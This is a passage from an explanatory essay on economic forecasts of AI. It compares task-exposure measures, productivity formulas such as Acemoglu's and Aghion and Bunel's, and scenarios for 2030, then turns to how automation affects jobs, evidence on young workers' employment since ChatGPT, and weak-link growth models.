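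Employment in the occupations where Copilot was most useful nevertheless grew by 4 percent between 2019 and 2024, while it fell by about 1 percent in those where Copilot was least useful. This is decent evidence that a high score didn't quickly lead to job losses. It is much weaker evidence about the present, because the data end in 2024 and AI agents have since become able to do far longer tasks on their own.

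### What exposure measures

After ChatGPT appeared, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues used a less demanding test than Frey and Osborne had. They called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for it without lowering the quality. GPT-4 and people familiar with language models each applied this test to the tasks in O*NET, and their ratings agreed closely. Epoch AI considers the explicit speed-up one of the method's strengths.

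The result depends heavily on whether the model may have help from other software. With a language model alone, about 15 percent of US workers' tasks passed the test for exposure. For the same model and tasks, allowing software built around the model, such as a tool that searches a firm's own files, raised the share to between 47 and 56 percent.

A task can be exposed in this sense without being automated. If AI cuts a two-hour contract review to 55 minutes, the task is exposed, but a lawyer still does it. Every task in the lawyer's job could be exposed even if AI couldn't do any of them alone. Whether the firm then needs fewer lawyers depends partly on how many more reviews its clients order. Because exposure is defined by a threshold, the same review wouldn't count as exposed if it took 65 minutes with AI, but it would count equally whether it took 55 minutes or a few seconds.

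Some researchers use "exposed" for a measure that already includes costs. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a language model rate 18,797 tasks in each of 124 countries. They define a task as exposed in a country if current technology, including robots and simple software, could realistically and economically take over a non-trivial share of the task's labor there. They record separately whether the technology would replace workers, assist them or do both. The share of tasks exposed ranges from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. In low-income countries, 43 percent of tasks would count as exposed under American conditions but don't under local ones. Eloundou and colleagues' test doesn't adjust for local conditions, because it is based on the time a model could save, which is the same wherever the worker lives.

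A forecaster who multiplied Garg and colleagues' exposure share by the fraction of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate would count the cost obstacle twice, because the share already takes cost into account.

### The productivity formula

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu forecast AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP) by multiplying four numbers:

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving × labor share

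The exposed share is the part of the economy's work that AI could do or speed up. The profitable share is the fraction of that work for which using AI would be worth the cost. The cost saving is the percentage by which AI reduces the labor cost of a task. Since wages are only part of production costs, this saving is multiplied by the labor share to get the saving on total costs.

The formula relies on Hulten's theorem. When one activity in an efficient economy becomes slightly cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by the percentage saved times the activity's share of spending. If contract review makes up 1 percent of spending and becomes 30 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.3 percent. The forecast is the sum of these gains over all the affected tasks.

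In the insurance office from earlier, AI could do 60 percent of the tasks. Using it would be profitable for two thirds of those tasks and cut their cost by 75 percent. If wages make up 57 percent of the office's costs, the formula gives a gain of 0.60 × 0.67 × 0.75 × 0.57, or about 17 percent. But the office has adopted AI for only two of the four profitable tasks, so its gain so far is half that. Using the profitable share in a forecast means assuming that firms will have adopted AI wherever it is profitable by the end of the forecast period.

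Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the formula in the same year with higher inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two forecasts. Over ten years, Acemoglu's inputs give a gain of 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66 percent, and Aghion and Bunel's give 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 6.8 percent. The first gain would hardly be visible in the statistics, while the second would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, a large effect in an economy where TFP normally grows by about 1 percent a year.

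The table shows what happens to each forecast when one input takes the value from the other.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's 0.66% becomes | Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% becomes | Part of the gap, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 1.99% | 2.28% | 47% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 1.44% | 3.15% | 33% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.98% | 4.62% | 17% |
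| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 0.71% | 6.42% | 3% |

No single input accounts for most of the difference between the forecasts. Because the inputs are multiplied together, changing Acemoglu's one at a time adds only about 2.5 percentage points in total, well short of the 6.2-point gap. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each input can be given a share of the gap. The natural logarithm of the roughly tenfold gap is 2.33, and that of the threefold difference in exposed shares is 1.10, or 47 percent of the total. The exposed and profitable shares together account for four fifths of the gap, so the dispute is mainly about how much work AI will affect, and much less about how large the gain will be where firms use it.

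### Differences of meaning and of fact

Definitions matter most for the exposed share. Acemoglu drew his 20 percent from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, but those ratings can support anything from 15 percent to more than 50, depending on whether tasks that need extra software count as exposed. This range is about as wide as the gap between his figure and Aghion and Bunel's. Two economists who agreed about every task could therefore still choose about 20 and 60 percent if they defined exposure differently.

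Forecasts also depend on how far AI will progress, which is a factual question. Acemoglu's figure reflects the models of 2023, and Epoch AI notes that such ratings go out of date quickly. AI has improved so much since 2023 that 20 percent now looks too low for a forecast that runs to 2034, at least if the figure includes tasks that AI can speed up only with additional software. It is less clear how much the figure should rise if it includes only tasks that AI can speed up without such software.

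Acemoglu took his profitable share from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. They found that firms could profitably automate only 23 percent of the exposed vision work at the prices of the time, mostly because custom systems cost too much up front. This was a reasonable starting point, since he had no comparable estimate for language models. But a bakery that wants a camera to inspect its dough has to pay for a specialized system, whereas a firm that wants help with its letters can use a general model and share its cost with millions of other customers. The profitable share should also grow over ten years as AI gets cheaper. Both points favor a number closer to Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent. If both forecasts refer to prices at the end of the decade, they use the same definition of "profitable", and the disagreement seems to be about the facts.

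The cost saving has the clearest shared meaning, but experiments measure it in different ways. Acemoglu averaged the results of two experiments, in which AI reduced the time for professional writing by about 40 percent and raised the output of customer support agents by about 14 percent. These aren't quite the same quantity, because when workers produce 14 percent more per hour, the labor cost of each unit falls by only 12 percent.

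His 27 percent also fits poorly with the exposed share. A task counts as exposed only if AI can at least halve the time it takes, which should save at least half of the labor cost. Using 50 percent instead would nearly double his forecast, to 1.2 percent. The lower figure is defensible because it comes from experiments with real workers, which are better evidence than a rater's guess about what AI could save. But if the lower figure is right, it is doubtful that so many tasks meet the standard for exposure.

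The exposed share and the cost saving have to come from the same set of tasks. Suppose AI saves 50 percent of labor costs on 20 of an economy's 100 equally large tasks and 10 percent on another 40. A narrow definition of exposure gives 20 percent of tasks with an average saving of 50 percent, or 10 percent of all labor costs. A broad definition gives 60 percent of tasks with an average saving of 23 percent, or 14 percent of all labor costs. Both estimates are reasonable, and they differ only because the broad definition includes the small savings. But combining the broad share with the narrow saving would give 30 percent, more than twice the true figure. High forecasts may contain this mistake when they take the share and the saving from separate studies.

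Acemoglu thought that even 0.66 percent was probably too high. The experiments covered tasks with clear goals and reliable measures of success, which AI can learn easily. Much other work, such as diagnosing a patient with several vague symptoms, depends on context and has no obvious right answer. He expected smaller savings there and lowered his forecast to about 0.53 percent. AI has since become much better at this kind of work, which weakens the argument for the reduction. Still, results from a few convenient tasks may not apply elsewhere.

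The labor share explains only 3 percent of the gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's. Both forecasts adjust for how labor-intensive the exposed work is, and their adjustments differ only slightly.

A more basic objection to all such forecasts is that the formula covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. It leaves out new products and faster science, which were a large part of what earlier technologies contributed. This omission matters more in longer forecasts, since new ideas take years to spread through an economy.

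### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar formula into a larger model of growth, wages and unemployment. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September 2026. Its three scenarios show what follows from different assumptions about AI between now and the start of 2030, but they don't come with probabilities.

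Two of their inputs resemble Acemoglu's but have different meanings. The first is the share of instances in which people actually use AI for the affected tasks, which replaces Acemoglu's profitable share. An instance is a single performance of a task, such as reviewing one contract. Their forecast is therefore explicitly about adoption and allows for firms that could profit from AI but don't use it. The second is the gain per instance, which they measure as a logarithm, making their numbers look higher. Their middle value of 0.45 means costs fall by 36 percent, or equivalently, productivity on the task rises by 57 percent.

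Percentages and logarithms give similar measures of savings when a task's cost falls slightly, but the difference grows rapidly as the cost approaches zero. If the savings in the earlier forecasts are percentages of cost, converting them to logarithms raises Acemoglu's result from 0.66 to 0.77 percent and Aghion and Bunel's from 6.8 to 8.7 percent.

The starting values also show how much measures of adoption can differ at roughly the same time. In late 2025, 18 percent of US firms used AI, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers. But firms that use AI do so for only some tasks and only some of the time. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that in mid-2026 people used AI in 10 percent of the instances of the tasks it affects. Those tasks make up 14 percent of the economy's work, according to a measure of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. Multiplying the two gives an estimate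 that people used AI in 1.4 percent of all task instances.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of their instances that use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in the cost of each such instance | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
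| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results** | | | |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

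In the substantial scenario, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2 percent, and the full model gives 3.1 percent. GDP rises by much more than TFP because firms respond by investing. The capital stock is 14 percent larger than it would have been without AI, which accounts for roughly 5 of the 8 percentage points of GDP gain. A GDP forecast can therefore look far more optimistic than a TFP forecast based on the same assumptions about AI.

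The modest scenario produces about the same TFP gain as Acemoglu's forecast, but in six years instead of ten. In both the extreme scenario and Aghion and Bunel's forecast, AI is used in 30 percent of the economy's work (50 percent times 60 percent in one, 60 percent times 50 percent in the other). The extreme scenario has about twice the TFP gain, almost entirely because it assumes a larger saving per task and measures it in logarithms. Economists regard Aghion and Bunel's forecast as optimistic but ordinary, while the extreme scenario has GDP growing 15 percent a year. The two give AI the same share of work but differ in how good it will be at that work, and how soon.

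The period over which growth is measured also affects whether the scenarios count as transformative. In the extreme scenario, AI adds an average of about 2.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over six years. But the gains arrive late, and TFP grows by 7.3 percent in the final year, compared with 1 percent without AI. Growth in that year clearly passes the test of three to five times normal TFP growth, while the six-year average only just reaches the lower end. The other two scenarios fail the test on both measures.

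Korinek and colleagues also address the objection about missing innovation. AI speeds up research in their model, but by 2030 this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical work and ideas accumulate slowly. They think this is probably a lower bound, since they leave out some of the ways research could improve AI itself. If they are roughly right, ignoring innovation causes little error in a forecast for 2030 but could seriously distort one for 2050.

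They also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and entered the answers into the model. The median respondent expected AI to be capable of work equivalent to 44 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030, which is close to the extreme scenario. But the median respondent also expected people to use AI for only 40 percent of what it could do, the same share as in the substantial scenario. The resulting GDP gain had a median of 8.6 percent. A poll about capabilities alone would have made the public's expectations seem considerably more radical than a poll about use.

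### From productivity to jobs

The productivity formula gives the same answer whether AI replaces a worker or makes the worker faster, because only the fall in cost matters, but the labor share depends on which of the two happens. In the substantial scenario, AI is used for 12 percent of the economy's work and replaces the worker in three quarters of those cases, or 9 percent of all work. One new human task appears for every four that machines take over, so people lose a net 6.75 percent of their tasks. Reducing a labor share of 60 percent by that proportion gives 56 percent, almost exactly the model's result. In the extreme scenario, the same calculation gives 44 percent. The model's result is slightly higher, at 45 percent, because the remaining human work becomes more expensive relative to what machines do, which raises people's share of spending a little.

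Forecasting unemployment requires further assumptions that have nothing to do with AI's abilities. The model divides workers into a cognitive group, such as managers and office staff, and everyone else, such as electricians and cooks. AI reduces the demand for cognitive workers, and those who lose their jobs have to look for work mostly in the other group. The more disruptive scenarios assume that this move is harder, so their higher unemployment comes partly from AI and partly from that assumption.

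How quickly wages adjust matters even more. In the extreme scenario, if cognitive workers' pay adjusted immediately, it would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed in 2030. If their pay adjusted very slowly, it would be 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent would be unemployed. Machines do the same amount of work in both cases, so a forecaster who knew exactly which tasks firms would automate by 2030 could still be wrong by a factor of nine about how many cognitive workers would be unemployed.

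## Replacing workers and assisting them

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US regulator has cleared. Yet radiologists are so scarce that some hospitals have backlogs of over a month. AI became good at parts of a radiologist's work, but hospitals didn't need fewer radiologists.

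Forecasts of job losses often treat four claims as one: that AI does a task, that each unit of output takes fewer hours of human work, that fewer people work in the occupation, and that total employment or the labor share falls. Each of the first three can be true without the next. AI can do a task without saving any time if somebody has to check everything it produces. If AI halves the time a radiologist spends on each scan but hospitals order three times as many scans, they need more radiologists. An occupation can also shrink for a century while total employment grows, as happened with farming.

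### From saved hours to jobs

Suppose an office translates 1,000 documents a month. Each document takes two hours of work at $50 an hour, and the office charges its cost of $100. AI then cuts the work to one hour but adds $10 per document, so the price falls by 40 percent, to $60.

The effect on jobs depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to the price. If the elasticity is constant, employment changes by this factor:

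new employment ÷ old employment = 0.5 × 0.6^(−elasticity)

The 0.5 is the fall in hours per document, and the rest is the growth in sales at 60 percent of the old price.

| Elasticity of demand | Documents a month | Hours of work (2,000 before) | Change in employment | Customers' spending ($100,000 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,291 | 1,291 | −35% | $77,460 |
| 1 | 1,667 | 1,667 | −17% | $100,000 |
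| 1.36 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0% | $120,000 |
| 2 | 2,778 | 2,778 | +39% | $166,667 |

Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the usual rule that employment grows if the elasticity is above one. This rule holds when the price falls by the same proportion as the hours per unit. The office's price falls by less because part of the saving pays for the AI, so employment grows only if the elasticity is above about 1.36. If the office faced no competition and kept charging $100, it would sell no more documents than before and need half as many hours, whatever the elasticity.

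In every row of the table, AI does the same work and augments the translators, who still work on each document and produce twice as much per hour. Yet with an elasticity of 0.5, more than a third of their work disappears. Labor substitution, meaning a fall in the demand for workers, therefore doesn't require machines to take over a whole task.

The labor share falls from 100 percent to 83 percent, because wages were all of the office's revenue before AI and are $50 of every $60 afterward. It falls by the same amount even when the office employs 39 percent more people.

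Total employment depends on how customers and the AI supplier spend the money that translators no longer earn. With an elasticity of 0.5, translators earn $35,450 a month less than before. Customers keep $22,540 of that to spend on other things, and the AI supplier gets the remaining $12,910. If customers spend their savings on restaurant meals, much of the money pays for other people's work, although translators may not want restaurant jobs. If all of the money ends up paying for chips and electricity, it supports far fewer jobs.

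### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo's task-based model does this accounting for the whole economy. As Gans summarizes it in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, automation has a displacement effect, because machines take over tasks that people did, and a productivity effect, because cheaper production raises demand, including demand for the work people still do. Innovation also creates new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement.

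Suppose an economy spends equal amounts on 100 tasks and people do 60 of them. If AI takes over six of those, the labor share falls from 60 to 54 percent, and workers' total pay falls unless output grows by about 11 percent (60/54 ≈ 1.11). If new tasks bring the labor share back to 57 percent, growth of about 5 percent is enough. A machine that is barely cheaper than the worker it replaces displaces as much labor as one that is far cheaper, but it adds much less to output. Mediocre automation can therefore be worse for workers than excellent automation, at least while plenty of tasks remain for people.

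Industrial robots seem to have displaced workers more than they helped them. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for US local labor markets, which imply that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. In a town of 100,000 people with 60,000 workers, 60 more robots would mean 200 fewer jobs. But firms buy industrial robots largely to do what workers on the line did, so the estimate is a weak guide to the effects of software that people also use to do their own jobs faster.

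New tasks are the hardest part to forecast. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* reports that 64.5 percent of the tasks that occupations lost between 1977 and 2018 were routine, while 75.6 percent of those they gained were abstract. New work also tends to pay a premium because few people have the expertise for it, according to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*. But the people who get the new jobs are often not the ones who lost the old ones. Autor and Thompson point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers. The historical record also covers only machines that couldn't learn new tasks by themselves. If AI can learn a new task as quickly as a person can, the task might go to AI from the start.

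### Which tasks disappear

The number of tasks that machines take over doesn't determine what happens to pay. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two occupations in which computers took over many routine tasks.

| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
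| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks used to spend much of their time on filing and arithmetic. Software took over this easier part, leaving problems that require training, such as complicated reconciliations. For inventory clerks, software took over the harder part of the job, including record-keeping and price calculations, and left the counting and stocking.

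Autor and Thompson explain the difference with two assumptions. Workers can do any task up to their level of expertise but none above it, and everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines haven't taken over. Removing the easy tasks therefore raises the average expertise of the remaining work. Fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. Removing the expert tasks opens the job to more people, so employment rises and pay falls.

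They tested this on 303 US occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rarer, more specialized words. When an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by about 18 percent, while its employment tended to fall. By contrast, employment and wages both grew in occupations that gained tasks.

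The clerks alone would be weak evidence. Online shopping greatly increased demand for warehouse work, so employers might have hired many more inventory clerks even if the job had never become easier. The average pay of accounting clerks would also rise if the worst-paid third left, without anyone getting a raise. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting jobs may also have fallen because customers didn't want much more bookkeeping as it got cheaper. They rule this out in their model by assuming an elasticity of demand above one. The pattern across 303 occupations is stronger evidence, but it comes from an era when software followed explicit rules, and AI may take over expert and easy tasks together.

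If they are right, an occupation can go through both changes in turn. Amazon's inventory systems first removed much of the thinking from warehouse jobs, which made them easier to enter. The company now plans to replace many of those workers with robots, and the remaining jobs could be fewer, more technical and better paid. In that case, a forecaster who extrapolated from the first wave of automation would get the direction of both pay and employment wrong.

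### When tasks depend on one another

In May 2026 Dario Amodei suggested that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people will do the other 10 percent. Gans asks when the remaining work becomes a better, more productive job and when it becomes a smaller job that fewer people do. Exposure scores can't distinguish the two cases because they treat tasks as independent and add them up.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, instead assume that output depends on the product of the task qualities, so doing one task badly lowers the value of the rest. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

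Imas works through a simple version. A job has n tasks, and a worker with h hours produces quality a for each hour spent on a task. If AI does k of the tasks at quality θ, output is

θ^k × (a × h ÷ (n − k))^(n − k)

In a hypothetical job with five tasks, a worker has five hours, and one hour's work has a quality of 1. AI can do any of the tasks at the same quality, and renting it for one task costs 1.6 times the value of the worker's original output.

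| Tasks AI does | Worker's hours per remaining task | Output | Output minus the cost of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.44 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 4.63 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.00 | −1.40 |
| 5 | None | 1.00 | −7.00 |

AI matches the worker's original quality on all five tasks, so a simple count would classify the job as 100 percent automatable. But the firm does best by keeping the worker for two of them. The worker's time has become much more valuable, and pay may rise with it. Gans and Goldfarb therefore conclude that adding up task exposure overstates displacement when tasks depend on one another.

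The table also shows why adoption can be abrupt. Using AI for only one task loses money, while using it for two or three is worthwhile. If the rent fell gradually from 2, the firm would use no AI until the rent reached about 1.8, and then automate two tasks at once. A forecaster who saw no adoption at a rent of 1.9 might wrongly conclude that the job was hard to automate.

The gains in this example are large because it assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, which is implausible for many tasks. An insurance adjuster who interviews a witness for two and a half hours instead of one doesn't learn two and a half times as much. If the extra time added nothing, the worker would use it to handle more claims, and the simple count of tasks would be a good guide to the hours saved. How far exposure scores overstate displacement therefore depends on how much extra time improves the remaining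 work, which probably varies widely between jobs.

Higher productivity also doesn't protect the number of jobs. Imas gives the example of a calculator factory whose ten workers each become ten times as productive. If customers don't want more calculators, the factory needs only one worker. The O-ring model therefore gives a stronger reason to expect good pay for the workers who remain than to expect most workers to keep their jobs.

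Imas argues that jobs with few tasks are most at risk. An employer that spends $10 million to automate a task gains much more if it is the last one workers do than if they still do 19 others. Long-haul trucking consists mostly of driving, so truck drivers could be at greater risk than management consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores. A commenter on the post concludes that consultants' value could keep rising as AI takes over more of their tasks, then collapse when it can do the last one. The economist Jakub Growiec describes a similar switch for whole economies, in which machines complement people until automation is complete and then replace them.

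### What "automation" and "augmentation" describe

Many proposals for AI policy assume that some technologies automate and others augment. In a 2022 essay, *The Turing Trap*, Erik Brynjolfsson argued that machines built to imitate people tend to replace them, which weakens workers' bargaining power and concentrates wealth. He argued that machines that do things people can't keep workers indispensable and create more value. He thought that engineers, business leaders and tax laws favored imitation too much.

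Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in 2023 in *Do We Want Less Automation?* that automating one person's task can augment somebody else. Navigation apps, for example, automated a skill that London taxi drivers spent years acquiring. This reduced the value of the drivers' expertise and allowed many people who didn't know the streets to drive for a living. Autor and Thompson make a similar point about proofreading, which is a minor chore for a professor but expert work for an editorial assistant.

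The reply is convincing as long as some of the work still needs people. It shows that developers can't tell whether a tool will help or harm workers just by asking whether it imitates a human skill. But if machines could do all the driving too, no new drivers would benefit, and Brynjolfsson's concern about bargaining power would apply in full.

How much of a task a machine takes over also depends on how widely its development cost is spread. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models the cost of making computer vision more accurate. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so many firms would save the most by having AI do part of a task and people do the rest. Li and colleagues estimate that individual firms could profitably automate about 11 percent of the work exposed to computer vision, measured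 by labor cost, mostly through partial automation. The share is much larger if one supplier can spread the development cost over the whole economy. The same technology might thus assist an inspector at a small factory but replace most of the inspector's work when a supplier sells it to every factory.

Whether AI automates or augments a task depends on how somebody uses it, but whether it substitutes for labor is a market outcome that also depends on demand, on the other tasks in the job and on who else can do those tasks.

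The Anthropic Economic Index tracks what people use Claude for. Claude itself sorts the conversations into automation and augmentation, based on how the user works with it. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a whole task or passes error messages back until the result works. It counts as augmentation if the user revises a draft with Claude, asks for an explanation or has Claude check their work.

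These labels don't measure what happens to jobs. A freelance programmer who hands all her bug fixes to Claude and takes on more clients counts as automating, but nobody has lost work. A manager who revises a report with Claude counts as augmented, even if a human assistant who used to help with the report now has fewer hours. To measure effects on jobs, the Index would need to record who did the work before and what happened to them afterward.

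Economists also use "augmentation" in another sense, so *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) replaces the Index's word "augmentative" with "complementary." In growth theory, labor-augmenting technology is anything that multiplies the effective amount of labor. AI that doubles a translator's output per hour is labor-augmenting in this sense, but it can still reduce the number of translators.

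### Employment since ChatGPT

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen produced the most prominent evidence that AI is affecting jobs. They use monthly records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, and sort occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10).

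This 19 percent is a gap between two groups, and it would still have been 9 percent if employment in the exposed jobs had stayed flat, because employment in the less exposed jobs grew. The gap also comes from weaker hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations didn't leave or lose their jobs more often than before. If displacement means that workers lose jobs or hours, the study found little sign of it, although weaker hiring may still keep some graduates from getting a first job.

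Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment hardly affects the total.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Economic Index labels to compare occupations. Among the youngest workers, each one-standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. More complementary use was not associated with a significant decline, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly higher employment. This pattern is their best evidence that AI is responsible, since higher interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce it.

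They don't claim to have measured AI's causal effect, though. More and less exposed occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 to 9 percentage points after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation, and the lower figure is only marginally distinguishable from zero. The adjustment might remove the effect of a weak market for graduates, but it might also remove part of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* adds that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers into exposed occupations in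 both the US and the UK.

One possible reason young workers suffer first is that firms change which tasks belong to which job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a senior job can survive automation while the junior job that used to include the automated task disappears. A law partner who once gave contract reviews to an associate may now give them to AI. The partner's job looks augmented, but the firm hires one fewer associate.

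In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that AI chatbots had little effect on pay or hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* linked surveys about chatbots to official records and compared people and workplaces that adopted them with those that didn't. Users saved an average of 3 percent of their time, but the effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 1 percent. A revised version put the bound at 2 percent after two years and found no effect in early-career jobs either.

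*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that most employers in exposed occupations had chatbot initiatives by then, so the lack of an effect doesn't mean that nobody was using AI. But time savings were only 3 percent, so large changes in hours were unlikely. The design also compares adopters with non-adopters, so it could miss an effect that both share. For example, firms without chatbots might also hire fewer graduates because they expect to adopt AI soon or are losing business to rivals that use it.

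In 2025 Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab measured how much the mix of occupations in the US had shifted since ChatGPT's release, and compared this with the shifts after computers and the internet began to spread. The mix was changing only slightly faster than in the early internet years, and part of the shift had begun before ChatGPT. This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval, but weak evidence about small groups. The measure also wouldn't detect job losses spread evenly across occupations.

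Unemployment among recent graduates hasn't jumped either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used US household survey data for June to August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Their unemployment rate was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it hadn't risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

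News reports often count the layoffs that companies themselves attribute to AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 such job cuts in the US in 2025, out of roughly 1.2 million that employers announced. These figures depend on what companies choose to say. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since this sounds better to investors than falling sales. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. The count also leaves out people whom companies would have hired if not for AI.

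These findings conflict less than the headlines suggest. Suppose a country's banks would normally hire 1,000 graduates as analysts, but because of AI they hire 800, and the other 200 find work in shops. Payroll data would show 20 percent fewer young analysts than expected. The graduates' unemployment rate wouldn't change, and the count of AI layoffs would be zero. The mix of occupations would barely shift. A comparison of banks that had adopted AI with banks that hadn't would show no difference if both had cut hiring equally.

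## Partial and full automation in models of economic growth

The O-ring model describes a single job, but similar reasoning applies to a whole economy. If machines do most tasks and people do the rest, total output may depend mainly on how much people can get done. Economists call the tasks left to people weak links. Every product needs them, so they hold back output when productivity in them grows slowly. In growth models with weak links, an economy where machines do 99 percent of tasks can be very different from one where machines do every task.

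### When some tasks become free

Most of these models combine tasks with a constant-elasticity production function. With n tasks, it is

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + αₙYₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is the economy's output, and Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task that people or machines complete. The weights α₁ to αₙ reflect how much each task matters and add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is here between tasks instead of between labor and capital. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, meaning that output is zero when any task goes undone. Doing unlimited amounts of only some tasks then raises output only up to a ceiling.

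The formula is simplest when σ is 0.5, because both exponents are then −1. With 100 equally important tasks, it becomes

Y = 100 ÷ (1/Y₁ + … + 1/Y₁₀₀)

Suppose people do one unit of every task, so output is 1. Machines then take over 50 of the 100 tasks and can do unlimited amounts of them for free. The fractions for those 50 tasks fall to zero, the sum falls from 100 to 50, and output doubles. If machines take over a share *a* of the tasks in this way, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−*a*).

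This assumes that displaced workers don't help with the remaining tasks. If they all move to those tasks and do them equally well, each remaining task gets 1/(1−a) times as much labor. Output then rises by the same factor again, for a total factor of 1/(1−a)².

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
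| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | Unbounded | Unbounded |

Output has no ceiling only in the last row. But the table shows levels of output, not growth rates, and output can grow very fast before it reaches a ceiling. If output rose a hundredfold over 30 years, it would grow by almost 17 percent a year. If the same rise took 18 years, growth would be about 30 percent a year, which meets the usual threshold for explosive growth even though people would still do a tenth of the tasks.

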